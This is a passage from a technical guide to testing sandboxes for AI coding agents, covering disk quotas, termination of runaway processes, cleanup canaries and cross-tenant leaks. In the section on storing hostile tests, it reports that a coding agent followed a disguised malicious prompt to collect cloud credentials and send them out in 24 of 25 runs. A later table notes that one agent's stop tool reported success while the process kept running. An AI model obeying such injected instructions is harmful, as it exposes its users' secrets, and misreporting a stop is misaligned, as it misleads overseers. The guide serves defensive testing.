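If the quota fails, the payload stops itself at 2 GB, and the tester has found the fault with 3 GB of the 5 GB disk still free. If the payload's own limit also fails, the disk fills up, but the outer machine can keep recording because its system files are on the other disk. The tester then uses the shut-off and discards the machine.

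| What happens | Peak use of the 5 GB disk | Verdict | Result of a write-permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quota refuses further writes | About 1 GB | Pass | Writable |
| The supervisor notices the excess later and stops the sandbox | Up to 2 GB | Depends on the delay the tester allowed | Writable |
| No quota applies | 2 GB | Fail | Writable |
| No quota applies and the payload's limit fails | Up to 5 GB | Fail | Writable |
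| The payload crashes before writing | Almost nothing | Not tested | Writable |

The stand-in checks only whether code has permission to write, but a quota limits how much it can write. As the last column shows, the permission check gives the same result in every row, so it can't distinguish a working quota from a missing one.

An error message isn't enough to show that a quota works either, because on some storage systems a program gets the same "No space left on device" error from a quota as from a full disk. AWS (2023) sells a test that fills a disk to reproduce this error, so that customers can see how their applications cope. If the payload had no 2 GB limit and the tester looked only for an error, a sandbox with no quota would produce one when the disk filled at 5 GB, and would seem to pass.

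The second row describes a common design. Kubernetes can measure storage by scanning files on a schedule, then stop a container that has used too much. Kubernetes' *KEP-1029*, a proposal to improve this, says that the scanning is slow and can be fooled, and that a container could use a lot of storage before Kubernetes reacts. At 200 MB per second, the payload's file would grow from 1 GB to 2 GB in five seconds, so the payload leaves the file in place afterwards to give a scan time to find it. The tester has to decide beforehand how large an excess is acceptable, and for how long.

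According to Kubernetes' *Local ephemeral storage*, scanning also doesn't count a deleted file that a program still has open, even though the file still takes up space. This case deserves a separate test. Kubernetes can use the operating system's accounting instead of scanning, but the documentation lists this as a beta feature that is off by default.

### Storing hostile tests

A hostile test can also cause trouble when someone runs it unknowingly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving the company's coding agent a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step told the agent to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs.

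Staff then shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a canary to the thread to detect whether anything picked up the prompt. Anthropic doesn't report that any agent did.

The canary was a sensible fix, but it could only reveal the prompt's spread, not prevent it. It also works only if the marker reappears somewhere people are monitoring, so an agent that followed the instructions without repeating the marker could have gone unnoticed.

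Coding agents read repositories and run the tests they find there, so an agent asked to "run all the tests" might run a disk-filling program on a developer's laptop. Hostile tests therefore belong in a separate store that ordinary agents cannot read. For malware samples, AWS recommends encrypted storage that only approved roles can open, with version history to guard against accidental overwriting. In chat and issue trackers, staff can refer to a test by its number and describe it in words. Test logs that contain the full payload need the same care, because an agent that investigates failures may read them.

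As a further safeguard, a payload can look for a marker that exists only on the disposable machine and exit if the marker is missing. The suite should record such an exit as "not tested".

Preventing accidents matters more than keeping hostile code secret. Almost any programmer could write a program that fills a disk, so hiding one achieves little. But a prompt that works on a current agent 24 times out of 25 should be more tightly controlled. Marchand and colleagues published 18 escape tasks, all based on known weaknesses, and kept a separate set private.

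### Shared clouds, provider rules and imperfect copies

A disposable machine rented from a cloud provider usually runs on hardware shared with other customers, so even if its virtual disk is expendable, the network and physical computer are not. The *Amazon EC2 Testing Policy* prohibits simulated traffic floods from rented machines, and AWS may slow traffic that surges past 25 gigabits per second. A company's own cluster has the same problem on a smaller scale if several sandboxes share a disk, so the 5 GB disk in the example must have its own reserved space.

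Cloud providers' rules differ, and whether a test needs permission can depend on what it is called. AWS lets customers run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on their own systems, without approval, but asks them to request permission for malware testing. Microsoft stopped requiring approval for penetration tests on its Azure cloud in 2017, but customers must still follow its *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement*. Customers may try to break out of certain shared containers, but if they succeed they must stop and report it immediately. The rules forbid all denial-of-service testing. It isn't obvious whether filling one's own small disk counts, so a careful tester would ask first. Customers who break the rules are responsible for any damage they cause by doing so.

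Microsoft also keeps its automatic defences running during tests. These could block a hostile action before the sandbox does, and the tester would then wrongly credit the sandbox. Checking which component blocked the action guards against this false pass.

The test copy may also differ from the production sandbox in ways, even small ones, that change the result. For example, one storage driver in Docker, a widely used container system, supports a disk-size limit only on disks that use the XFS format and a particular mount option, according to *overlay2*, a change to Docker's code and documentation. A limit that works on the tester's XFS disk might therefore be unavailable on a production server with another format. The tester should build the copy from the production configuration and compare kernel versions, disk formats and mount options before relying on the result.

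A very small test in production can catch some problems that tests elsewhere miss. If the operator gives one production sandbox a 10 MB quota, a payload that tries to write 12 MB will test the production quota control on the real disk. If the control fails, the payload will exceed the quota by only 2 MB. The operator still has to check separately that ordinary sandboxes receive their 1 GB quota.

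## How do you check that a runaway program has been stopped?

A sandbox has stopped a program once none of the program's processes are running on the host. The tester has to count those processes from outside the sandbox, because a supervisor can correctly report that it killed the process it started while that process's children keep running. Linux has several ways to stop a program, and some stop more of its processes than others.

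### From one process to all of them

Termination usually starts when a code block's time runs out and the supervisor sends it a signal, a short message that the kernel delivers to a process. A program that receives SIGTERM can save its work and exit, but it can also ignore the signal. SIGKILL forces the process to end. Debian's manual page on signals lists only two that a program cannot catch, block or ignore: SIGKILL, and SIGSTOP, which pauses a process without ending it.

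systemd, which manages background services on most Linux systems, sends SIGTERM, waits for a set delay, and then sends SIGKILL to whatever is left. Straight after SIGTERM it also sends a signal that wakes paused processes, so that they can exit cleanly. An administrator can turn off the SIGKILL step, and then a program that ignores SIGTERM keeps running.

Killing a process does not kill its children. The kernel gives them a new parent, normally the first process on the system or in the container, and they keep running. Many supervisors don't handle this because of the tools they use. The run function in *subprocess*, Python's standard library for starting other programs, accepts a time limit. When time runs out, the function kills the process it started and waits for it to exit. If the supervisor passed the command to a shell, that process is the shell, and the agent's program may be the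 shell's child. A lower-level function, communicate, doesn't kill the process when time runs out, so the caller must do it.

A surviving child can also make the supervisor hang. Python's communicate function reads output until every process holding the output channel has closed it, and a child normally inherits that channel. A contributor to Python's bug tracker pointed out that the function may block indefinitely even after the process has terminated. The tester needs a separate timer because a test that waits for the supervisor to answer might never finish.

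A supervisor can signal several processes at once if they share a process group. According to Arch Linux's *kill(2)*, calling `kill` with the negative of a group's ID sends the signal to every process in that group. Python can start a program in its own group, and the program's children normally stay there. But a process can move itself to a new group, as background services routinely do, and then the signal won't reach it.

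A PID namespace gives a container its own list of processes. The first process in the namespace gets number 1 and adopts orphaned processes. According to *pid_namespaces(7)* in the Linux man-pages, if process 1 ends, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every other process in the namespace. A process can't avoid this by leaving, because its membership is fixed when it starts.

A container's first process receives a SIGTERM from outside only if it has set up a handler for that signal, so an ordinary program in that position can seem to ignore a stop request. SIGKILL always gets through. A larger drawback is that killing the first process ends the whole container. An agent may run many code blocks in one container, along with services it still needs, so the supervisor can't kill the first process after every timeout.

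The supervisor may already use control groups to cap memory and processor time, and it can give each code block its own group. A new process starts in its parent's control group and stays there when the parent dies. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, when the supervisor writes a 1 to the group's cgroup.kill file, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every process in that group and in any groups below it.

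This also works on a program that keeps creating new processes. If a supervisor lists the processes and kills them one at a time, more can start after it has read the list. The Linux kernel's *[PATCH v3 1/5] cgroup*, which added the file, prevents this by marking the group before the killing starts. If a process in a marked group creates a child, the kernel kills the child immediately.

A process can leave its control group only if it can write to the kernel files that move processes between groups, so the sandbox must prevent the code from writing to them. By default, systemd stops a service by killing every process in its control group. The systemd manual recommends against killing only the main process, because the others can then keep running while systemd considers the service stopped.

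### How to count survivors

Control groups also let the tester check whether any processes are still running. The kernel keeps an entry called "populated" for each group, which is 1 while the group or any group below it contains a live process and 0 otherwise. A second file lists the process IDs in one group, which helps to identify any process that is still running.

Other ways of finding survivors are less reliable. A tester who follows parent-child links from the original process will miss any child whose parent has died. Checking by process number can find the wrong process, because the kernel reuses numbers. The tester can send "signal 0", which only checks whether a process exists, but the number may now belong to an unrelated process. Numbers also differ between namespaces, so a process that is number 7 inside its container has another number on the host, and the tester can't look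 it up there by the number the code printed.

Measuring processor use is a poor substitute for counting processes, because a program that is waiting or frozen uses almost no processor time. Freezing, a control-group feature, pauses every process in a group until someone unfreezes it. The processes keep their memory and can resume where they left off, so a supervisor that freezes a runaway program has not terminated it.

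MicroVMs need a different check, because the guest kernel keeps its own process list and the host's list shows only the virtual machine monitor. If the supervisor shuts down the microVM after a timeout, the tester can confirm on the host that the monitor process has exited. If the microVM stays up for the next code block, the tester has to count processes inside the guest. That count is weaker evidence than one made on the host, because hostile code with administrator rights in the guest could tamper with it.

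### Which limit does each behaviour test?

A runaway program can hit other limits besides a deadline. The table lists the main hostile behaviours, the limit each one tests, and what the tester should look for on the host.

| Hostile behaviour | Limit tested | Effect of the limit | Evidence on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops forever | Deadline in elapsed time | Kills | No processes remain after the grace period |
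| Ignores SIGTERM | SIGKILL after a delay | Kills | No processes remain after the delay |
| Leaves background work and exits | Kill that covers the whole control group | Kills | No processes remain, although the first one exited normally |
| Keeps creating processes | Maximum number of processes | Refuses new ones | The kernel's count of refusals rises |
| Keeps taking memory | Hard memory limit | Kills one or more processes | The kernel's count of out-of-memory kills rises |
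| Fills the disk | Space quota | Refuses writes | Space in use stops growing at the quota |
| Prints forever | Output limit | Discards the excess | The saved output and the supervisor's memory stay small |

Several of these limits contain the damage without ending the program, so a complete test must also check that the deadline stops it.

#### CPU time and elapsed time

CPU time is the time that processors spend executing a program, while elapsed time is the time that passes on a clock. If a code block is limited to ten seconds of CPU time in total, four processes that each keep a processor busy will use that up in two and a half seconds. A program that sleeps may never use it up, which is why Forišek recommended that contest judges also limit elapsed time.

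A third kind of control limits the rate of use. The kernel's cpu.max setting caps the CPU time a group of processes may use in each period. If it allows 50,000 microseconds in every 100,000, an endless loop runs at half speed forever. The kernel records how often and for how long it throttled the group, so the tester can confirm that the limit works. Throttling doesn't stop the loop, so termination needs a separate test.

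#### Memory

Linux has both a throttling limit and a killing limit for a group's memory. When a group passes memory.high, the kernel slows its processes and tries to reclaim memory. The kernel never kills a process for passing this limit, and the group can exceed it in extreme conditions. The documentation recommends memory.high when an outside program monitors the group and responds. When a group reaches memory.max and the kernel can't reclaim enough memory, the kernel invokes its out-of-memory killer.

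The kernel's out-of-memory killer may end one process and leave the rest of the code block running. The memory.oom.group setting makes it kill every process in the control group, except those with special protection. The test should use several processes, because a single-process test gives the same result whether the setting is on or off.

The tester should also check the limit on swap, which is disk space that the kernel uses as slow extra memory. Swap has a separate limit, and by default it is unlimited, so a program can keep growing past its memory limit by using swap. The payload must write to the memory it requests, because Linux normally supplies physical memory only when a program uses it. A payload that only requests memory may never reach the limit.

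#### Processes, disk and output

The process limit, pids.max, counts threads as well as processes. Once a group reaches it, attempts to create more fail with an error, but the existing processes and threads keep running and may keep trying. The limit is useful even with a memory limit, because a program that keeps creating processes can use up the available process IDs before it runs out of memory.

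A disk test can easily check the wrong limit. The kernel's io.max setting limits how many bytes or operations per second a group of processes may send to a disk, not how much space they may fill. At 10 megabytes per second, a program can fill a gigabyte in 100 seconds. Killing the program stops it writing but doesn't delete the files it wrote or undo anything it did on other machines.

Endless output can use up the supervisor's memory as well as fill the disk. Python's communicate function holds everything it reads in memory, and its documentation warns against using it for large or unlimited output. UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, a guide to writing sandboxes for the institute's Inspect framework, sets a default limit of 10 megabytes on the output of one command and tells developers to discard the excess. If a supervisor stops reading at the limit instead, the output channel fills up and the program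 waits for space. The program then prints nothing and uses no processor time, so it looks as if it has stopped, but the process still exists.

### What a reported timeout means

A supervisor often controls the code through other software. Inspect, for example, can send a command to Docker and wait for an answer. If no answer comes in time, the command may have run for too long, or Docker may have failed to respond. UK AISI's guide distinguishes these cases by attaching a reason to each timeout:

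- "command" means that the command passed its deadline.
- "no_response" means that a separate, later wait for the sandbox to reply ran out. The command may or may not still be running.
- "unknown" means that the sandbox software can't tell, for example because one timer covers both the command and the communication.
- No reason at all means that the sandbox software doesn't classify timeouts.

Inspect's Docker sandbox reports "command" when a timer inside the container ended the command, and "no_response" when the timeout on the host expired. Its local sandbox, which runs commands directly on the machine running the evaluation, always reports "command".

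Even a timeout labelled "command" doesn't prove that everything has stopped. The sandbox software chooses the label, possibly by guessing from the exit code and the time taken, and the label covers only the command, not any processes it started. Partial output doesn't help either, because it can appear with any kind of timeout.

Retries can leave a hostile test with two or three copies of the runaway program. Because container services are sometimes unreliable, Inspect by default lets sandbox software repeat a command after a timeout, at most twice and for up to 60 seconds each time. The Docker sandbox may do this when its wait on the host runs out, even though the first copy may still be running. The tester should turn retries off, as UK AISI advises for any command whose effects should not happen twice.

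The institute introduced these reasons to make scoring fairer. A coding benchmark can count a program that runs too long as a wrong answer, but it shouldn't penalise a model because Docker stopped responding. In a sandbox test, the reason can help explain what went wrong, but the verdict should depend on how many processes are still running.

### MemMux: counting processes after shutdown

*MemMux* (Muku, 2026) measured how many processes remain after different tools shut down a set of coding agents. The program of the same name is for developers who run several agents on one computer. Once a second, it records each agent's processes and the memory they use.

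To stop an agent, MemMux signals all of the agent's processes while the first one is still running, because the links that identify the others disappear when it exits. If the first process has already exited, MemMux uses the process numbers it recorded earlier. It doesn't need administrator rights or use control groups.

Muku compared three launchers on a Linux server, which were a raw launcher, tmux and MemMux. The raw launcher started each agent directly and later killed only the agent's first process. Tmux, a tool for keeping many terminal sessions open, ran each agent in its own pane and then shut down normally. All three launchers ran the same scripted program in place of a real agent, and each copy had one child process that held memory. Ten seconds after shutdown, Muku counted the processes that were still running. In a further experiment, Muku forcibly shut down three real Claude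 Code agents (version 2.1.197) while they were working.

| Launcher | One scripted agent | Ten scripted agents | Three real agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 process, 30.6 MiB | 10 processes, 303 MiB | 3 processes, 525 MiB |
| tmux | None | None | None |
| MemMux | None | None | None |

(A MiB, or mebibyte, is slightly more than a megabyte.)

The raw launcher left half of the processes running every time. It does what Python's run function does at a deadline, so a simple supervisor could easily have the same fault. The results from the real agents suggest that the problem is not limited to the scripted program. Muku acknowledges that the result gives no reason to prefer MemMux to tmux for shutting agents down.

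The zeros are weaker evidence about hostile code. The scripted program only took memory, started a child, printed and slept. Muku also counted survivors only among processes already known to belong to an agent. In another test, ten children detached themselves from their agents, and MemMux reported all ten. Those children stayed alive for several seconds, long enough for a program that checks once a second to find them.

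Muku describes the cases that MemMux would miss. If a child process detaches before MemMux has detected it, MemMux never reports it, however long it survives. MemMux can also miss a child it has already detected if that child detaches and exits between two checks. Without control groups, MemMux has no kernel limit to fall back on. The measuring program also shares MemMux's code for adding up memory, so one bug could affect both in the same way.

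Muku also tested memory growth with twelve scripted agents on a machine with 15.3 GiB of memory. The raw launcher and tmux ran all twelve, which filled the memory and moved about 2 GiB into swap. MemMux had a budget of 7,500 MiB and peaked at 7,479 MiB with no swap, mainly because it made some agents wait. That peak is only 21 MiB under the budget, and the test would have missed a brief excess between two measurements. A sandbox tester can avoid this uncertainty by reading memory.peak, where the kernel records a control group's highest memory use.

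Looking for child processes more often would narrow the gaps but use more processor time. With ten agents, MemMux already used 2.7% of processor time, above Muku's target of 2%. A supervisor that can use control groups doesn't need to look for child processes, because the kernel tracks them from the start.

### Coding agents' own stop commands

Coding agents can start background tasks, such as a local web server, and some have a tool for stopping them. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three command-line agents stop such tasks. Each agent ran in fresh containers, and the results were judged from each container's state, including its process table, rather than from what the tool reported. Each agent behaved the same way in all five of its runs.

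| Agent and version | What happened to the background process |
|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.289 | The stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running |
| Codex CLI 0.160.0 | The agent stopped the right process by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session |
| Gemini CLI 0.62.0 | The agent could list background processes but had no tool to stop them |

The failure in Claude Code occurred because the task's identifier referred to a wrapper around the process rather than the process itself. Gemini CLI's identifiers have the same weakness. This finding makes a Windows user's report that an agent tool kept deleting files after indicating it had stopped more credible.

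Codex CLI did best, but a program can ignore Ctrl-C, so a hostile test should include one that does. Li and colleagues also found that none of the three agents has a setting to limit memory.

These tests cover the agents' own tools, not sandboxes. If a sandbox ran each code block in its own control group and the supervisor killed that group, it would still catch the process that Claude Code left behind. But a supervisor that relies on the agent to stop its own background tasks would miss it. The results apply to the versions tested, and Li and colleagues have reported them to the vendors.

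### Example: three children and a ten-second limit

Suppose a code block has a ten-second limit. Its first process starts three children and then waits. One child loops, one sleeps, and one moves itself to a new process group, as a background service might. All four processes exit on their own after 60 seconds.

At 10 seconds, the supervisor kills the first process and reports "timed out". At 20 seconds, the tester checks the host and finds the three child processes still running. The report is correct that the program reached its deadline, but the sandbox has failed the test because it didn't stop all the processes.

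Before the run, the tester needs to set a grace period, which is how long after the deadline the supervisor may take to stop the program. For example, a supervisor might be designed to send SIGTERM at a 10-second deadline and SIGKILL five seconds later. Allowing two more seconds for SIGKILL to take effect gives a grace period of seven seconds. The sandbox passes if the host has no processes from the code block at 17 seconds and still has none at 20. A supervisor that sends SIGKILL at the deadline needs a shorter grace period, such as two seconds.

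A runaway program has been stopped only when none of its processes survive. Muku's target was to have at least 99.5% of an agent's processes gone within ten seconds, which would allow two survivors in a block of 400. That may be acceptable for measuring wasted memory, but a single hostile process that survives can start more.

The table shows what the tester would find with three designs of supervisor. All of them report "timed out".

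| What the supervisor kills | Processes at 9 seconds | At 17 seconds | At 20 seconds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first process only | 4 | 3 | 3 | Fail |
| The original process group | 4 | 1 | 1 | Fail |
| The code block's control group | 4 | 0 | 0 | Pass |

If fewer than four processes are running at nine seconds, the verdict is "not tested". The later checks must come well before 60 seconds, because the payload exits by itself then and every supervisor would seem to pass. The tester should also run the block once with no deadline and confirm that all four processes are still there at 20 seconds.

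The matching permitted case is a block that starts three children, finishes normally after eight seconds and should return its answer.

One clean run is not enough, because some failures depend on timing. A supervisor that kills processes one by one may succeed on most runs but occasionally miss a child process that starts at the wrong moment. Li and colleagues calculate that after five identical results in five runs, the true rate of that result could still be as low as 57%, at 95% confidence. By the same method, a hundred clean runs raise that figure to about 96%. The tester should use a payload that stays below the process limit and is still creating processes when the deadline arrives.

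To fix the example supervisor, its developers should make it start each code block in its own control group and kill the whole group at the deadline. It should then wait until the kernel shows the group as empty before it reports that the block has stopped and records the time limit as the reason. If the group is still not empty when the grace period ends, the supervisor should report that termination failed and destroy the whole sandbox.

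## How do you check that nothing is left behind?

Cleanup has worked if nothing from a run survives except what the operator chose to keep. Checking this takes two runs. The first leaves a canary marker everywhere state could survive. The supervisor then resets the sandbox, and the second run searches for the markers from inside while the tester searches the host.

### Where state survives

As AI Engineer recounts, Lampson warned in a 1973 paper that a service can leak information it received legitimately, including through state it keeps between calls. The table lists eight places to check in an agent sandbox.

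| Place | Example of a leftover | What destroys it | Does deleting the sandbox do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process memory | A customer's name in a variable | Ending the process | Yes, if every process ends |
| Scratch files | A spreadsheet in the temporary directory | Deleting the sandbox's own disk layer | Yes |
| Caches | A downloaded package | Deleting the cache | Only if the cache is on that layer |
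| Connections | An open database login | Closing the connection at both ends | Usually |
| Credentials | A key that still works | Revocation by the service that issued it | No |
| Snapshots | A saved copy of memory and disk | Deleting every copy | No |
| Shared folders | A changed file on the host | Deleting or restoring it on the host | No |
| Outside services | A database record or a sent email | An action by that service, if one exists | No |

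A key is text, so the code may have copied it elsewhere before the supervisor deleted the sandbox. Expiry dates help, but AI Engineer cites a case in which Vault, a program that manages secrets, couldn't revoke an expired database login because the database was unavailable.

If the supervisor takes a snapshot during a job, every sandbox it later starts from that snapshot will contain the job's data. The copies may also share random seeds and access tokens that should be unique. Snapshots can last for hours. For example, AWS offers microVMs that keep their memory and disk while suspended, with a total lifetime of up to eight hours.

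### Warm reuse on AWS Lambda

Warm reuse deliberately keeps some of this state. AWS Lambda, for example, runs customers' code on demand. Starting a new environment takes from under 100 milliseconds to more than a second, according to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, so Lambda freezes the environment after each call and keeps it for the next one. Fewer than 1% of calls typically need a new environment.

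When Lambda reuses an environment, the next call inherits several things:

- Variables that the code defined outside its main function keep their values.
- Database connections remain available.
- Files stay in the temporary directory, /tmp, which holds between 512 and 10,240 megabytes.
- Background processes that had not finished start running again.

Background processes are hard to check for, because a frozen process can look as if it has ended and then resume during another user's job.

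If a call crashes or times out, Lambda restarts the software running the code for the next call but doesn't clear /tmp. Any files a hostile program wrote there remain after it times out and its process is killed, so Lambda could pass a termination test but fail a cleanup test on the same run.

AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies* warns that data may persist in an environment for hours. Lambda reuses an environment only for the same function, so data doesn't pass between unrelated AWS customers this way. But a company might run code for all its own users through one function, and then one user's code could read data left behind by a stranger's.

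AWS (2025) added a tenant isolation mode for such companies. The company attaches a tenant's identifier to each call, and Lambda never reuses an environment for a different tenant. AWS's *Tenant isolation* notes that the company must choose the mode when it creates the function, that Lambda charges extra for each new environment, and that all tenants share the function's permissions. If those permissions cover a whole database, one tenant's code could still read another tenant's records.

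AWS demonstrated the mode with a small canary test, using a function that counts its calls in memory. Tenant A's first two calls returned 1 and 2, and tenant B's first call returned 1. Tenant A's second result shows that Lambda reused the environment. Tenant B's result is weaker evidence, because Lambda sometimes creates a new environment for other reasons, and the counter would then also start at 1. Running the same calls with the mode off would show whether the counter can cross between users at all. The demonstration covers only memory, so /tmp and the database need separate tests.

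### Leaks between ChatGPT sessions

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a security blog post, gives the likely cause of the file leak between ChatGPT sessions that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in *A New Era in LLM Security*. OpenAI gave each user one container for all their sessions, including those with custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that other people build). The maker of a malicious GPT could therefore read or overwrite files from the user's other conversations.

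The post recommends checking each session's hostname, the name of the machine it runs on. Matching names suggest that two sessions share a container, so comparing them is a quick first check for any sandbox. OpenAI fixed the problem in May 2024, about six months after the blog's author reported it.

Data can still pass between separate containers. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported a hidden channel between different ChatGPT accounts. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the accounts' containers exchanged data through a shared internal service. OpenAI has since closed the channel. A test that looked only inside the containers could have missed it, and resetting a container doesn't clear data from a service outside it.

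ChatGPT's containers can do more now than when Wu and colleagues tested them. Simon Willison, a software developer, showed ChatGPT 5.2 running shell commands and installing a package, so a reset may have to remove installed software as well as uploaded files.

Cleanup at the end of a session can come too late. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park's study for the security company Trend Micro, described a background process in ChatGPT's sandbox that altered links in the documents a user uploaded. The end-of-session reset stopped the process, but sessions could last several hours. By then the user might have sent colleagues altered documents, which the reset would not repair. Testers should look for leftovers between code blocks as well as between sessions.

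### How to run a canary test

A basic canary test has five steps:

1. The tester records the host's processes, mounted folders, snapshots and open connections.
2. Run A puts a different random marker in each place, and the tester confirms from outside that all the markers are there.
3. The supervisor resets the sandbox exactly as it would between two ordinary jobs.
4. The tester searches the host and any outside services.
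5. Run B searches from inside the sandbox, and the tester then checks the host again in case run B's arrival restarted something.

A different marker for each place lets the tester trace a leftover to its source, even if a program has copied it elsewhere. The markers should also be new for every test, so that a leftover from an earlier test isn't mistaken for a new one.

Run B's code must not contain the markers, or it will find its own copy. The tester can give all the markers a recognisable format, have run B report every piece of text in that format, and compare the results with a list of the markers kept outside the sandbox. The supervisor's log may also contain the markers. That is fine if the operator meant to keep the log, but run B shouldn't be able to read it.

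The tester should first try both searches without a reset, while the marker is still there. If a search misses the marker then, finding nothing after a reset doesn't show that the marker is gone, and the result for that place should be recorded as "not tested". A search can easily miss the marker on a host that compresses or encrypts its disks, because the marker's text no longer appears in the stored data.

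If run B finds a marker after the reset, one job can read another's data. If only the host search finds it, the next job can't reach the data, but the supervisor hasn't destroyed it, and a later configuration change could expose it.

The matching permitted case is a file the operator wants to keep. Run A exports a result, which should still be in storage after the reset. Without this check, a supervisor that deleted everything would pass.

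### Example: eight markers, one survivor

Suppose an operator resets a container between jobs by killing its processes, deleting its disk layer and restoring a shared project folder from a clean copy. The supervisor also deletes snapshots, revokes credentials and sends a test server a request to remove any records the job created. Run A plants eight markers. Both searches worked in a trial without a reset.

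| Place | What run A does | Does run B find the marker? | What the tester finds outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process memory | Keeps the marker in a background process | No | No process from run A |
| Scratch file | Writes it to /tmp | No | Run A's disk layer is gone |
| Package cache | Adds a harmless package with the marker as its name | **Yes** | **The package is in a folder on the host** |
| Connection | Logs in to the test server under the marker's name | No | The server has no open connection from run A |
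| Credential | Receives a canary key | No | The issuing service rejects the key |
| Snapshot | Keeps the marker in memory while the supervisor saves a snapshot | No | The snapshot is gone |
| Shared folder | Writes it to a project file | No | The file matches the clean copy |
| Outside service | Creates a record on the test server | No | The server has deleted the record |

The scratch file is gone, so the supervisor did delete the container's disk layer, and the package must have been stored somewhere else. The host's list of mounted folders shows that the operator attaches the same package cache to every container to avoid downloading a package more than once. The operator had listed the project folder for cleanup but forgotten the cache.

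This fault is worse than a leak of package names because run B installs software from a folder that run A can write to. A hostile job could tamper with a package there and affect every later job. The operator could make the cache read-only or give each tenant a separate one. The tester should then repeat the test with new markers and check that ordinary installations still work.

Other patterns point to other faults. If the markers in /tmp and the cache survive but the one in memory does not, the supervisor probably restarted the processes without replacing the disk, as Lambda does after a failed call. If only the marker in memory survives, the supervisor restored the files but left a process running.

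### Restoring files but not processes

Some agent systems restore files without restarting processes because they often need to return to an earlier state. For example, an agent may try one fix for a bug, return to the starting point and try another. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring only the files doesn't work because the running process still has file contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. Restoring only the process leaves its memory referring to files that have since changed.

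For example, an agent changes a setting in a file from 8000 to 9000 and starts a web server, which reads the setting once. The supervisor then restores the file to 8000, but the server is still using 9000. Comparing the files would reveal nothing wrong, so the test needs a process that reports the value it has in memory.

DeltaBox saves files and processes together, between the agent's actions. To restore a saved state, it switches the files before letting the restored process continue. Restoring took 1.86 milliseconds on average in coding tasks. Copying the original files back and repeating the agent's earlier commands instead took 14.2 seconds, most of it spent restarting the agent and repeating the commands.

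Dong and colleagues also use DeltaBox to clean up after software tests, which leave caches and temporary files that could affect an agent's later steps. DeltaBox saves the state, runs the test, keeps the result and then restores the saved state.

DeltaBox restores the folder that holds the task's code, but not files outside that folder, the guest kernel or the program that handles network connections. A canary outside the folder could therefore survive. This may be acceptable when one agent is trying different solutions to one task, but it isn't enough when the sandbox is being handed to another customer.

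*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite design, which frees memory by destroying idle sandboxes and rebuilds them when their agents need to continue. Processes, caches, services and live connections disappear, but the workspace and its files remain. A newly built sandbox can therefore contain old data by design, so a tester should check that the supervisor attaches the right workspace to each agent.

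TenonAgent destroys a sandbox only after it has saved a checked record of everything needed to rebuild it. If any part of this preparation fails, it keeps the sandbox to avoid losing work. But a supervisor that moves sandboxes between tenants should never assign a sandbox to another tenant unless it can confirm that the reset worked.

### When cleanup is interrupted

A cleanup program can stop halfway, so Inspect cleans up in several stages. An Inspect evaluation consists of samples, which are individual test items, and each sample can have its own sandboxes. According to UK AISI, Inspect calls one cleanup function at the end of each sample and another after the tasks have finished. An operator can also start cleanup with a command.

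The second function removes containers left behind when someone presses Ctrl+C while the first is still cleaning up a sample, as well as resources that don't belong to any one sample. To do this, the sandbox software has to keep a list of the environments it has started. If an operator has turned off automatic cleanup, for example to examine a failed run, the second function should instead print the containers' identifiers and instructions for removing them.

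If the evaluation program crashes, both automatic functions may fail to run, and any list kept only in the program's memory is lost. That leaves the manual command, which has to find the leftover containers some other way, such as by their labels. A tester can check this by killing the evaluation program outright and then running the command.

#### Cancellation during start-up

A supervisor may create a folder, issue a credential and build a container before any code runs. If the user cancels after the credential exists but before the supervisor has recorded it, nothing will revoke it. The tester should cancel after each step and compare the host with its state before the test. AI Engineer also recommends cancelling while the code is creating a child process. Each test needs many repetitions because the timing matters.

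#### A supervisor crash during teardown

Suppose the supervisor kills the processes and then crashes before it deletes the files. The tester restarts it and immediately requests a new sandbox. The supervisor should finish cleaning the old sandbox before giving it to anyone.

DeltaBox makes a saved state available only in the last step of saving it, so if a crash interrupts the save, no one can restore the incomplete state by mistake. A supervisor could likewise mark a sandbox "available" only after checking the reset. If it marked the sandbox first and cleaned it second, a crash between the two would expose the old data.

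#### Two tenants at once

A channel between two sandboxes may work only while both are active, so a test that runs them one after another would miss it. To catch it, two tenants run at the same time, each with its own markers, and each keeps searching for the other's. The search should include every internal service that both can reach, because the leak that Check Point found went through such a service.

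The tester then ends one tenant's run. That tenant's markers should disappear, while the other tenant's files, processes and connections should stay intact. A supervisor that cleans up by deleting everything in a shared temporary directory would fail this check.

### Effects that no reset can undo

A sandbox can't recall an email once it has been sent, even if it deletes its own copy. The same applies to payments, published files and records in other companies' databases. Dong and colleagues say that DeltaBox does not undo changes on remote systems. After a rollback, an agent can safely repeat a package download, but repeating a database write could create a second record.

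AI Engineer describes a case in which the supervisor can't determine whether there is anything to undo. The code sends a service a request to make a change, and the service makes it, but the reply is lost. The supervisor then reaches its deadline and kills every process. The change remains after the sandbox is gone, but the supervisor has no evidence of whether it was made.

The remedy is to give each request a unique identifier, which the service stores with the change. The supervisor can then check the outcome with the service before retrying, and the service can detect repeated requests. If the change must be undone, the supervisor has to send a second request that cancels its effect, such as a refund, and that request can also fail.

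To test how the supervisor handles an uncertain result, the tester can run a local server that accepts a write but deliberately sends no reply. The supervisor should report the result as unknown, then look up the write on the server and find exactly one record. It fails the test if it reports that the write failed, or if it tries again and creates a second record. A real service may not offer such a lookup.

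It is safer to check an action before it takes effect. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) mentions Cordon, a system that holds back an agent's outside actions until it has validated the whole task. This works better for an email that can wait than for a search whose answer the agent needs immediately.

### How leftovers change a later score

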